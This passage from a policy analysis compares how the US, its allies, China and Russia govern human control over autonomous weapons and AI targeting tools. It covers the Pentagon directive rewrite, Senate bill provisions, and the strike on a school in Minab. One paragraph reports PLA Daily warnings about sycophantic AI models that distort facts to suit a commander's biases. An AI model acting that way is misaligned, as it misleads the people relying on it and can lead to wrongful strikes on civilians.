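The memorandum's intent to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", quoted in Senator Ruben Gallego's June 12 letter to Hegseth, suggests which is more likely. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 edition, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text was already adaptable to new technologies and that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He is probably right about reliability where weapons might hit American troops. That is less reassuring for civilians, because a drone that reliably finds every air-defence vehicle can still kill people in a nearby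 house.

Besides asking about the danger of friendly fire, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how it would protect civilians there. Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on such weapons, had staff assigned specifically to the issue of civilian harm. Gallego requested answers by June 26 and told NOTUS the week after sending the letter that none had come. A single senator can't compel a reply, though a committee can issue subpoenas and Congress can withhold money.

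While the rewrite was under way, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The directive does not require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could use these capabilities without one and would not have to amend the directive. On July 24, Just Security described the update as still pending.

### Changes outside the directive

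The Pentagon can also give AI a larger role without changing the directive. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), published on June 26, the Pentagon updated its doctrine on choosing targets and expects AI to become more important in that work. Life.ru, a state-funded Russian tabloid, was relaying a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. The headline translates as "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars", which is a stronger claim than the article's summary makes. A larger role could mean anything from sorting satellite images to drawing up the whole target list.

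If the report is accurate, though, the change needed no senior review or waiver. Doctrine sets out how staff plan attacks, and the directive doesn't cover the decision-support systems they use. A commander could go from striking ten targets a day found by analysts to striking several hundred proposed by software, all with ordinary missiles, without any change to the directive.

On September 30 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A one-page memo of November 30 sets out the timetable (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin initial operations by October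 1.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, according to Vincent. But under the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't come. This means the Pentagon intends to build as much of the command as existing powers allow.

The command could affect human oversight even if the directive doesn't change. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and the armed services currently certify that operators are trained well enough to exercise judgment. If the command took over certification, the organisation responsible for quickly supplying troops with drones would also decide whether those troops were ready to use them. The armed services already have a similar conflict of interest, but they have other missions besides autonomous warfare.

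### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress had already legislated on other aspects of military AI. The defence authorisation act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI, including one that set up a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI. The drafts for 2027 went further, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a standard of human judgment into its version of the bill.

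Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. The committee also took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9.

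| Subject | The 2023 directive | The Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The Pentagon's leadership, or the president by order | Congress |
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Decision-support systems | Outside its scope | Covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons |
| Senior review | Required for some autonomous weapons | Becomes a legal requirement |
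| Intervention | The Pentagon can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Operators can supervise and stop the system, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control |
| Records | Staff can audit the technology and its data sources | The system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Accidents | No common register | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
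| Nuclear weapons | No ban | AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate |

The draft covered in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which is roughly what the Pentagon's policy already requires. The headline is misleading because the draft would not ban autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reads the committee as largely endorsing them, and the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

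The draft bans AI from monitoring, profiling or targeting people in the United States, although the Arms Control Association found its protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. Its nuclear ban covers only the decision to launch, not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning both.

"Ultimate human responsibility" may add little to "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it sounds stronger. Kelly's bill defines the phrase in terms of "the ability of a human", and the committee would require systems that *enable* commanders and operators to exercise it. A weapon could therefore comply even if its commander doesn't use that ability. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't define "appropriate" either.

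The more specific clauses would be harder to satisfy. A jammed drone that can abort by itself arguably satisfies the directive. But the Senate text requires a fail-safe for manual control, and nobody can manually control a drone that can't receive orders. Lawyers could read this as requiring only that the drone have the feature, even if it doesn't work in every situation. A stricter reading would make the drone unlawful, along with many of the weapons the committee wants the Pentagon to use more.

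Keeping records would also be awkward, because the drone destroys its memory when it hits the target. It would have to transmit a record of how it selected a vehicle before impact, which jamming may prevent. The army could still keep the software version, the launch settings and the video received before the link failed. Investigators could then run the same software on similar images and see what it tended to misclassify as an air-defence vehicle.

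### Did the provisions survive?

None of this is law yet. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate both released versions of the bill on December 8. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and on research and testing include standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, but they list no section on human judgment.

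Whether negotiators kept the Senate's provisions is unconfirmed. Those two titles have no human-judgment section, but Congress often puts rules about department policy elsewhere in a defence bill, for instance among the general provisions.

### What would a statute add?

The main advantage of a statute is that neither the Pentagon nor the president alone could repeal it. A statute would also change the meaning of "any lawful use". If Congress required human judgment by law, a vendor could accept an "any lawful use" clause and still refuse to support a use that broke the requirement. Anthropic would then have part of what it wanted from the government without negotiating for it.

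Horowitz is relaxed about the rewrite, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing legislation to "[enshrine] the centrality of the human" in decisions on force. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) also calls for robust safeguards in the 2027 act.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave NOTUS the best reason for caution. He said that if you make a policy on AI, "you're going to find six months later it's outdated". A rule that required a live video link, for example, might soon rule out weapons that are safer without one. But Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year and could correct such a mistake in the next one. Becoming outdated is also a more serious problem for detailed technical requirements than for a general duty to exercise judgment, which has remained in the directive since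 2012.

Enforcement would still be difficult. A statute wouldn't let the lorry driver's family sue unless Congress expressly created that right, and courts might refuse to hear the case even then. Presidents sometimes claim that a law intrudes on their powers as commander in chief. Congress's best tool is its power to forbid spending on a weapon that lacks the required tests. To use it, Congress needs to know how the tests went, and the committee would give much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, and a legal duty to test thoroughly won't achieve much if the office can't afford the testers.

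### The Iran campaign

The directive applies to little of a modern air war, as the 2026 American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, shows. The Navy was firing Tomahawk cruise missiles by February 28. NOTUS writes that systems such as Claude and ChatGPT can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets in the war. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. If so, the Pentagon was relying on Claude for work that Anthropic's two proposed limits would probably have allowed, since a system that suggests targets to people is neither an autonomous weapon nor domestic surveillance.

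A thousand attacks in a day, or one every 86 seconds, could still allow careful human judgment, because many officers can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war. An hour of scrutiny for each target would take 1,000 hours, or 125 officers working eight-hour shifts, which the American military could provide. Whether it did, and what those officers checked, is much better evidence about human oversight than the number of strikes.

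The strike on a girls' school in Minab drew the most attention to the software. NOTUS states as fact that the United States hit the school by mistake early in the war, and that someone had labelled the site a military facility. It attributes the error to data that was reportedly outdated. It does not report that AI proposed the school as a target, and the strike alone doesn't show this. People can make the same mistake without AI, as in 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and officials blamed outdated maps and databases.

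To determine AI's role, investigators would have to establish where the label came from and when someone last checked it. If software then moved the site up a list of targets, they would also need to know whether the officer who approved the strike could see how old the data was and had time to question it. AI could have made the error worse by presenting an old record as part of a new recommendation. It could also have had no role, if planners had put the school on a list years earlier. A better system might have caught the mistake by comparing the record with recent satellite images.

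The directive does little to resolve any of these questions. Its general duty of care applies, but a person who selected the school from an outdated file would still have exercised judgment, and the missile would have worked as designed.

The Senate's requirement to keep target-selection data and logic would give investigators more evidence if the final law covers decision-support systems, but it would mostly help after a strike. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The approving officer would need a warning that the file was old, and enough time to have someone look at the site again, to prevent another Minab.

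## How do the rules of US allies differ?

The main US allies, like the United States, try to keep people in charge of weapons without requiring someone to approve every attack. Several allies also renounce "fully autonomous" weapons, which the United States does not, but they define the term so narrowly that it would usually not include the brigade's loitering munition. The bigger practical differences are in who approves a new weapon and whether the rules cover targeting software.

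The United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan set out their standards of human control in policy documents and internal orders, not statutes, and their governments can change these documents and orders about as easily as the Pentagon can change its directive. But all six countries have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires a weapons review, which checks whether troops could use a new weapon lawfully. The United States never ratified the treaty and conducts its reviews under its own policy.

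### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets a standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Humans can be involved by supervising the weapon live or by setting its operating limits in advance. The ministry's example of the latter is a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles.

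In the statement, Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the government explained that by "fully autonomous" it meant weapons operating without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. The promise therefore adds little to the standard. It may still allow a drone to pick its own target inside an area an officer has marked on a map, because marking the area may count as enough human involvement.

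In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told the committee that the US directive was not an exact template for Britain and that its standard of human judgment was "ambiguous and possibly elastic". The same is true of the British term "context-appropriate". In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed Britain's acceptance that some weapons are unacceptable but complained about the lack of detail. Another group, Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that the Ministry of Defence's claims were "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

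The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is an internal order to the ministry's staff that supplies some of the procedure missing from earlier rules. It uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which the US directive does not use, and says that human involvement appropriate to the context is the way to achieve it. Unlike the US directive, it also covers decision-support systems, such as software that recognises objects in surveillance video or suggests a plan of attack.

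JSP 936 requires officials to rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, counting only the risk that remains after safeguards. The rating determines who must approve it:

| Remaining risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The armed service or other large defence organisation running the project |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the ministry's investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

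The rulebook gives weapons "special attention" but doesn't make clear whether every AI-enabled weapon must go to the ministry's central AI unit or only the riskier ones. A project team that trusts its own safeguards could also rate the remaining risk as moderate and keep the decision at a lower level. An independent check of the rating is therefore important, but the rulebook recommends independent ethics assurance for significant risks without requiring it.

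The UK defence ministry's cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Under the note, teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. That leeway is sensible for office software but generous for a weapon.

Approving a weapon is separate from deciding who may approve strikes with it. According to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a British targeting directive, used alongside the rules of engagement, defines the permitted targets and who can take which decisions. Ministers and senior officials make the most sensitive decisions themselves. They couldn't do this for most targets in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, and Tollast and colleagues expect mid-level or even junior commanders to decide instead.

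Some UK officials want to loosen the standard. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, published in late May 2026, reports that ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, wanted a human in the loop but also the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was consistent with existing policy. Carns is right if this means relying on limits set before launch, which the 2022 statement already allows. Making human involvement entirely optional, as some officials reportedly want, would change the policy.

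Plans for the Digital Targeting Web, a British network meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, show signs of the same pressure. The 2022 statement made teams of people and machines the "default approach", but Tollast and colleagues found the phrase "automation by default, human by exception" in slides for a March 2026 industry day. The phrase could refer to routine work, such as sending a drone to look at something a satellite has spotted. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, describes a hypothetical attack on an island base in which human "deciders" still confirm the threat. But according to the slides, legal and ethical checks must also "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards add steps, so nobody should expect them to make targeting faster.

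### France, Germany and the Netherlands

France renounces fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own mission, but allows "partially autonomous" ones. The main text, a 2021 opinion by the Defence Ethics Committee, makes this distinction. The committee advises the armed forces minister.

The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework people gave it, and can decide to act without a commander having assessed the situation. A partially autonomous weapon may still identify and attack targets by itself, but only after commanders have assessed the situation and set limits on time, place and conditions.

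Few armies would want the kind of weapon France renounces, because a commander couldn't rely on it to stick to its task. The renunciation may matter more as AI becomes able to plan whole missions. If a commander told such a system to suppress enemy air defences, it might plan to burn the fuel lorries as the quickest method, though nobody had authorised it to attack them.

The French opinion is a policy statement and creates no equivalent of the Pentagon's senior review. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, had already promised in 2019 that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control. A successor could abandon that position without asking parliament. Weapons must still pass procurement and the legal review, but neither depends on a published measure of how much a person must decide.

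Germany has relied mainly on political commitments. The 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely removed" from human control, but an agreement between governing parties isn't law, and that coalition has since left office. The defence ministry reviews the legality of new weapons under an internal regulation.

The German parliament has more say over military purchases and deployments than most parliaments. By long practice, the defense ministry takes contracts worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, and sending armed forces on operations abroad generally requires the Bundestag's consent. This gives elected politicians two chances to ask how a drone chooses its targets. But they don't have to ask, and approving a contract or mission doesn't set a standard of human control.

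The Dutch standard is "meaningful human control", which the government accepted after two of its advisory bodies recommended it in a 2015 joint report. Under the report's approach, humans can exercise this control in the "wider loop" of planning an attack, not only at the moment of firing. A commander could therefore meet the standard by choosing the weapon, the area and the type of target with enough information. This too is a policy position. In the legal review of new weapons, a committee of lawyers and military specialists advises the defence minister.

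The Dutch report also defined autonomous weapons more narrowly than the US directive, as weapons that nobody can stop after launch. The US definition includes weapons with a supervisor who can intervene. Under the Dutch definition, the brigade's drone would seem to become autonomous only when it lost its radio link. Dutch and US officials could therefore make the same promise about "autonomous weapons" but be referring to different drones.

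### Australia and Japan

Australia set out its approach, which it calls a "system of control", in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. Under this system, people exercise control in layers throughout a weapon's life, so no single decision has to guarantee human control. The layers include design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement, orders for a particular operation, and assessment after an attack.

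The layers can compensate for one another. If a crew loses its video link, others may still have tested the weapon well and restricted it to open desert. But people in each layer can assume that the important judgment happens in another. For example, engineers may expect the commander to avoid towns, while the commander assumes the engineers made the drone safe to use there.

The UN paper describes policy and is not an order to troops. In March 2026 the defence department added an AI policy that requires lawfulness, adherence to a set of values-based principles, and controls proportionate to the risk. An opinion article on The Cove objects that published doctrine still doesn't turn these requirements into a standard that a commander could apply to a target recommended by AI. The author, who writes from experience of such operations, suggests that units write their own procedures in the meantime,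 such as having a second officer approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm.

Japan concentrates on an earlier stage, with June 2025 defence ministry guidelines that cover AI in the research and development of defence equipment. Officials first classify each project as high or low risk, mainly by how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive function. High-risk projects then undergo a legal and policy review, which should stop any that would break international law or produce a fully autonomous lethal weapon without human involvement. A technical review follows, covering matters such as operators' understanding, reliability and safety.

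Japan's guidelines are administrative policy, and the defense ministry runs the reviews itself. Reviewing a drone early can save money because changing a design costs less than recalling finished drones. But an early review can't determine how a commander will use the weapon years later, so Japan's standard for actual attacks still depends on the law of war and on operational orders.

### NATO and the European Union

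NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principle on responsibility, as quoted in The Cove, requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

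NATO's AI principles are a political commitment among its members. They do not require a specific official to approve a weapon, and every major ally can reasonably claim to meet them. A NATO board is working on a certification standard that could make them more precise, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook. Until then, the label "NATO-compliant" is little help in determining what a crew has to decide.

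The European Union has no common rule either. Its AI Act, which imposes duties on the makers and users of AI, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sold the drone's image-recognition software to a civilian police force, the Act could cover the police use but would not cover the military version, even if the code were identical.

The EU's European Defence Fund, which supports joint weapons research, can't pay for lethal autonomous weapons that would strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. A member state can still develop such weapons with its own money. Because the restriction refers to strikes against humans, a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't cover a drone that targets vehicles, even if they have crews inside.

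### The brigade's drone under allied rules

If British, French and Australian brigades used the version of the loitering munition that picks its own targets, they probably wouldn't have to approve each strike. Neither would an American brigade after the senior review. The countries' rules differ on how the drone enters service and which changes to it would cause problems.

In Britain, the commander's limits could count as context-appropriate human involvement over empty countryside, but the case would be much weaker over a motorway. The US directive would normally require the senior review. The British rulebook bases the level of approval on the remaining risk, so the drone might need a minister's approval or only the army's.

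Britain is stricter about the version of the drone whose crew must approve each target vehicle. American rules class that version as semi-autonomous and exempt it from the senior review, but Britain's JSP 936 still requires an ethical risk assessment because the drone uses AI to find the vehicles. If the manufacturer adds a setting that lets the drone choose targets after losing its radio link, British officials must assess that mode too, even if it is unused, because the British rule clearly covers each mode. An unused setting might not trigger the senior review under the American flowchart.

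France would treat the original drone as partially autonomous and therefore permissible, provided that a commander had assessed the area and set the limits. If the drone could extend its search to the next valley or switch its target to fuel lorries on its own initiative, it would fall into the category of weapons France has renounced. The US directive also requires a weapon to stay within its commander's intended time and area, but it has no matching category. A French official should therefore refuse a drone that could rewrite its targets, while an American official would have to judge whether it met the directive's standard.

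Australia's decision is harder to predict. Its system of control does not rule out the drone, and no published standard specifies how good the commander's information must be. Lawyers would review the drone, testers would measure its mistakes, and the rules of engagement might confine it to certain areas. Australia's limits could be tighter or looser than the American ones, depending on what officials wrote in the rules of engagement.

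### When allies fight together

A country that joins a coalition keeps its own rules. NATO members place forces under an allied commander but keep ultimate command of them, and they can attach restrictions, known as caveats, to how those forces are used. In past air campaigns, national representatives at the headquarters could refuse missions for their own country's aircraft. If a British officer refused to send a drone over a town, the allied commander could ask an American unit to do it.

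Coalitions have managed a similar difference over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan have joined the treaty that bans them, while the United States has not. Treaty members may fight alongside countries that use the weapons, but they may not use them themselves or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. Autonomous weapons are harder to keep separate because allies may share the software and data that several weapons depend on.

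A shared weapon generally has to meet the rules of whoever is using it at the time. If an American crew launches the drone and hands it to a British crew halfway through the search, the British crew must follow British rules from then on, and might have to shrink the search area or order the drone home. If jamming starts just after the handover, the British crew may be responsible for a weapon whose limits it didn't choose and can't change. Allies would do better to agree before launch to use the stricter side's limits.

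**Shared target data** creates a less visible problem, because the weapon may belong entirely to one country while most of the judgment happened in another. In a hypothetical case from The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's AI, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds. Partner analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has to ask whether to work to the partner's standard or Australia's.

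Australian commanders keep their Australian legal obligations when they work with coalition partners. One article claims that in practice, however, they follow whichever standard the partner built into the targeting tool. It offers no survey to support this, but the claim is plausible because commanders can't weigh information that the screen doesn't show.

The recommendation in the example has a confidence score of 0.94. If all seven targets on the list have that score, each has a 94 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, then the chance that at least one target is wrong is about 35 percent. If the partner considers 0.94 high enough and the tool shows only a green tick, the Australian has accepted the partner's threshold, probably without knowing what it was.

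Britain's JSP 936 is stricter about the foreign AI Britain uses than about the AI it shares. When Britain uses foreign AI or related data, a designated officer "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy, which makes the check compulsory. When Britain shares its own, the officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy, but this is only recommended practice. The weaker rule is realistic because Britain can't supervise an American strike, but it means that British data could contribute to an attack that British troops would have had to refuse.

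*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, under a partnership announced in August 2026. Britain can train military AI there on battlefield data. Video from a real war is more useful than staged footage, but software trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do worse in a desert or a port. A British officer would need to check for that, and also check whether the Ukrainian labels were correct.

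**A weapon bought from an ally** has to pass the buyer's own checks. If Britain bought the drone from the United States, it would need a British legal review and a statement of AI ethics assurance, even if the Pentagon had completed its senior review. The officials signing these would want to know how often the drone confuses civilian lorries with air-defence vehicles, and under what test conditions, but the seller may regard the results as secret. JSP 936 relies heavily on this kind of testing because it accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system.

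A single check at purchase is not enough, because a software update could help a system recognise more vehicles but also cause it to make different mistakes. The Cove recommends that Australia repeat its legal review when somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. The same rule would make sense for the drone. Repeating the review would be tedious if updates arrived every week, so lawyers would need to separate minor fixes from changes that affect which targets the software selects.

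A buyer may also worry about who can switch the weapon off. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that American technology takes away some of Britain's sovereignty, but that Britain can develop advanced capabilities without giving up the alliance. Cole and Wilkinson also report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch". A remote off-switch controlled by Americans would technically be a form of human control, but it wouldn't give a British commander control, and it might disable the drone during a battle for reasons unrelated to civilians.

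Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain to keep relying on American technology anyway. On September 22, 2026, the two governments announced a partnership on AI and autonomy, partly to help their forces work together. Tollast and colleagues also recommend that allies align their targeting policies and systems, which would reduce duplicate strikes and confusion. Alignment could mean either that the Americans adopt Britain's checks on decision-support software or that Britain drops them to keep up. Some practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that rigorous safeguards were an unacceptable risk against enemies who don't feel bound by them.

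A partner's choices can also harm countries that take no part in an attack. On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that jamming confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If that is what happened, the outcome depended on the limits Ukraine had set for its drones, regardless of Latvia's rules for its own.

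## What do China, Russia and states now at war require?

China and Russia both say that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, but neither has published anything comparable to the US directive. Most of what outsiders know about their positions comes from papers their diplomats submitted to the UN. The papers show other governments what each state would accept in a treaty, but they do not bind its drone crews. Ukraine and Israel have published even less about human control, but soldiers, companies and journalists have described how both countries use AI in war.

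### China

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) would divide these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Autonomy:** nobody intervenes in its task or controls it at any stage.
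- **No way to stop it:** once it starts, nobody can end the operation.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggests banning weapons that have all five features, on the model of the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. The ban would cover very few weapons. It wouldn't cover an old-fashioned landmine, which kills whoever steps on it and which nobody controls or can call off, because a mine doesn't learn. The brigade's loitering munition has perhaps two of the features. It is lethal, and the crew can't stop it while jamming blocks the radio. But people chose its search area and type of target, it attacks only what its software classifies as an air-defence vehicle, and that software doesn't change in flight.

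The ban would restrict China very little, because no army has much use for a weapon that ignores every order to stop and attacks regardless of the target, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the threshold leaves out many of the capabilities China is developing. Chinese delegates don't accept that their definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in an online post, *China’s position on autonomous weapons*, they said that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. Even if they are right, a lack of oversight is only one of the five features in China's definition.

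China's "acceptable" category covers only weapons that are always under human control, that people can suspend at any time, and that comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Taken literally, this excludes the brigade's drone as soon as jamming cuts the radio. The drone isn't "unacceptable" either, and China doesn't explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category. The Lieber Institute assumes that China would permit them with "appropriate" human involvement, which is probably right because the Chinese paper lets each country decide on its own measures.

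China also wants states to distinguish weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people, but it sets no rule based on that distinction. China's definition covers only weapons platforms with a lethal payload, so it excludes decision-support systems.

China's support for a treaty has varied. According to Lawfare, China backed a binding protocol in 2016 but left this out of its next position paper in April 2018. A few days later, its delegation called for a ban. By 2024 it supported a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", and in November 2025 it abstained when a UN General Assembly committee called for urgent action. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol at the November 2026 conference.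 China risked little by doing so, because its idea of what the protocol should ban was so narrow.

#### Chinese military doctrine

No order from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) on human control of weapons is public. *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war that relies heavily on AI. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review the legality of new weapons, but it discloses very little about how it does so.

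The PLA does publish commentary, which officers can ignore. On New Year's Eve 2024 its newspaper, the PLA Daily, argued that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) describes the same article as preferring that people plan and AI execute. The brigade's drone fits that division of labour, since a commander plans the search and the software carries it out.

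Other Chinese writers expect people to do less. A PLA Daily article summarised in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) describes having a human in the loop as a stage on the way to having one on the loop. The American research organisation CNA (2021) found that most Chinese writers expected humans to keep command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical combat. In August 2026 the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University went further and recommended using AI to automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026).

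Some PLA writers also worry about the advice commanders will get. In June 2026 the PLA Daily warned of AI models that alter the facts to suit their users' biases, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). If a commander hopes to find air-defence vehicles in a village, the software could falsely identify them there, and the commander would still be the one who approved the strike.

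Political pressure in China favours more autonomy. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the PLA to strengthen its use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). Lim (2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*) doubts that the PLA can keep its newspaper's promise about human command.

#### What Xi told Trump

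China's leaders make the same promise abroad. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, reports in *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) that a November 2025 Chinese white paper endorsed the principle that humans must remain "the ultimate decision-makers in war". The think tank considers the principle reassuring to diplomats but inconsistent with what the PLA is doing.

In November 2026 Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). One version was that humans should be involved in *any* military decision that AI makes, and the other was that neither side should launch a *major military operation* without human involvement.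 The second version would let the brigade's drone select every target itself, because a commander ordered the launch. The article includes no Chinese confirmation or agreed text, so nobody outside the talks can tell which version Xi accepted, if either.

### Russia

Russia mainly argues that existing law is enough. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on autonomous weapons or for adapting international humanitarian law to them. Russia (2018) had already argued that existing highly automated systems should not count as autonomous weapons, and in 2021 Russia called the existing legal regulation sufficient.

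Russia's definition of lethal autonomous weapons is about as narrow as China's list of unacceptable weapons. It covers only a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. Ordnance includes munitions, so on a literal reading a loitering munition can't qualify, however autonomous it is. A robot vehicle that fired missiles might qualify, but only if its operator had no part in the mission.

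Russia calls human control an important constraint. It says that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off, but the control system could be another computer. Russia would let each state choose its own form of control, which need not be direct. The methods it lists include tests in real conditions, trained operators, timely deactivation, quality control in the factory, and limits on targets, area and duration.

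Many of these measures are also in the US directive, but the directive requires them of every weapon it covers, while Russia presents them as ways a state *can* exercise control. A Russian official could accept a drone with no abort function because it was reliable and its search area was small, and still describe it as under human control.

Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that it has no general relation to law and only makes the discussion political. No treaty on the law of war uses the phrase, but Russia offers no other minimum requirement, so its position gives outsiders no standard for judging a weapon.

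It is much clearer about who is responsible. The official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use must know how the weapon works and answer for the result. If the brigade's drone killed a lorry driver, investigators would start with the commander who chose the box.

The Russian Foreign Ministry also argues that suitable autonomous weapons can be much more effective than human operators and make fewer errors. That may be true when the operator is a tired pilot. But the 2024 submission lists the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the human factors whose harmful effects these weapons can reduce. Some of those attitudes protect civilians, since a pilot with a conscience may refuse an unlawful order that software would carry out.

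Russia has a 2022 concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability, which would make it the closest Russian counterpart to the US directive. Russia says it conducts legal reviews of new weapons, as Additional Protocol I requires, but points out that the treaty doesn't oblige it to publish the results. Russia has not made public whether any senior official must approve an autonomous weapon.

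#### Russian weapons in Ukraine

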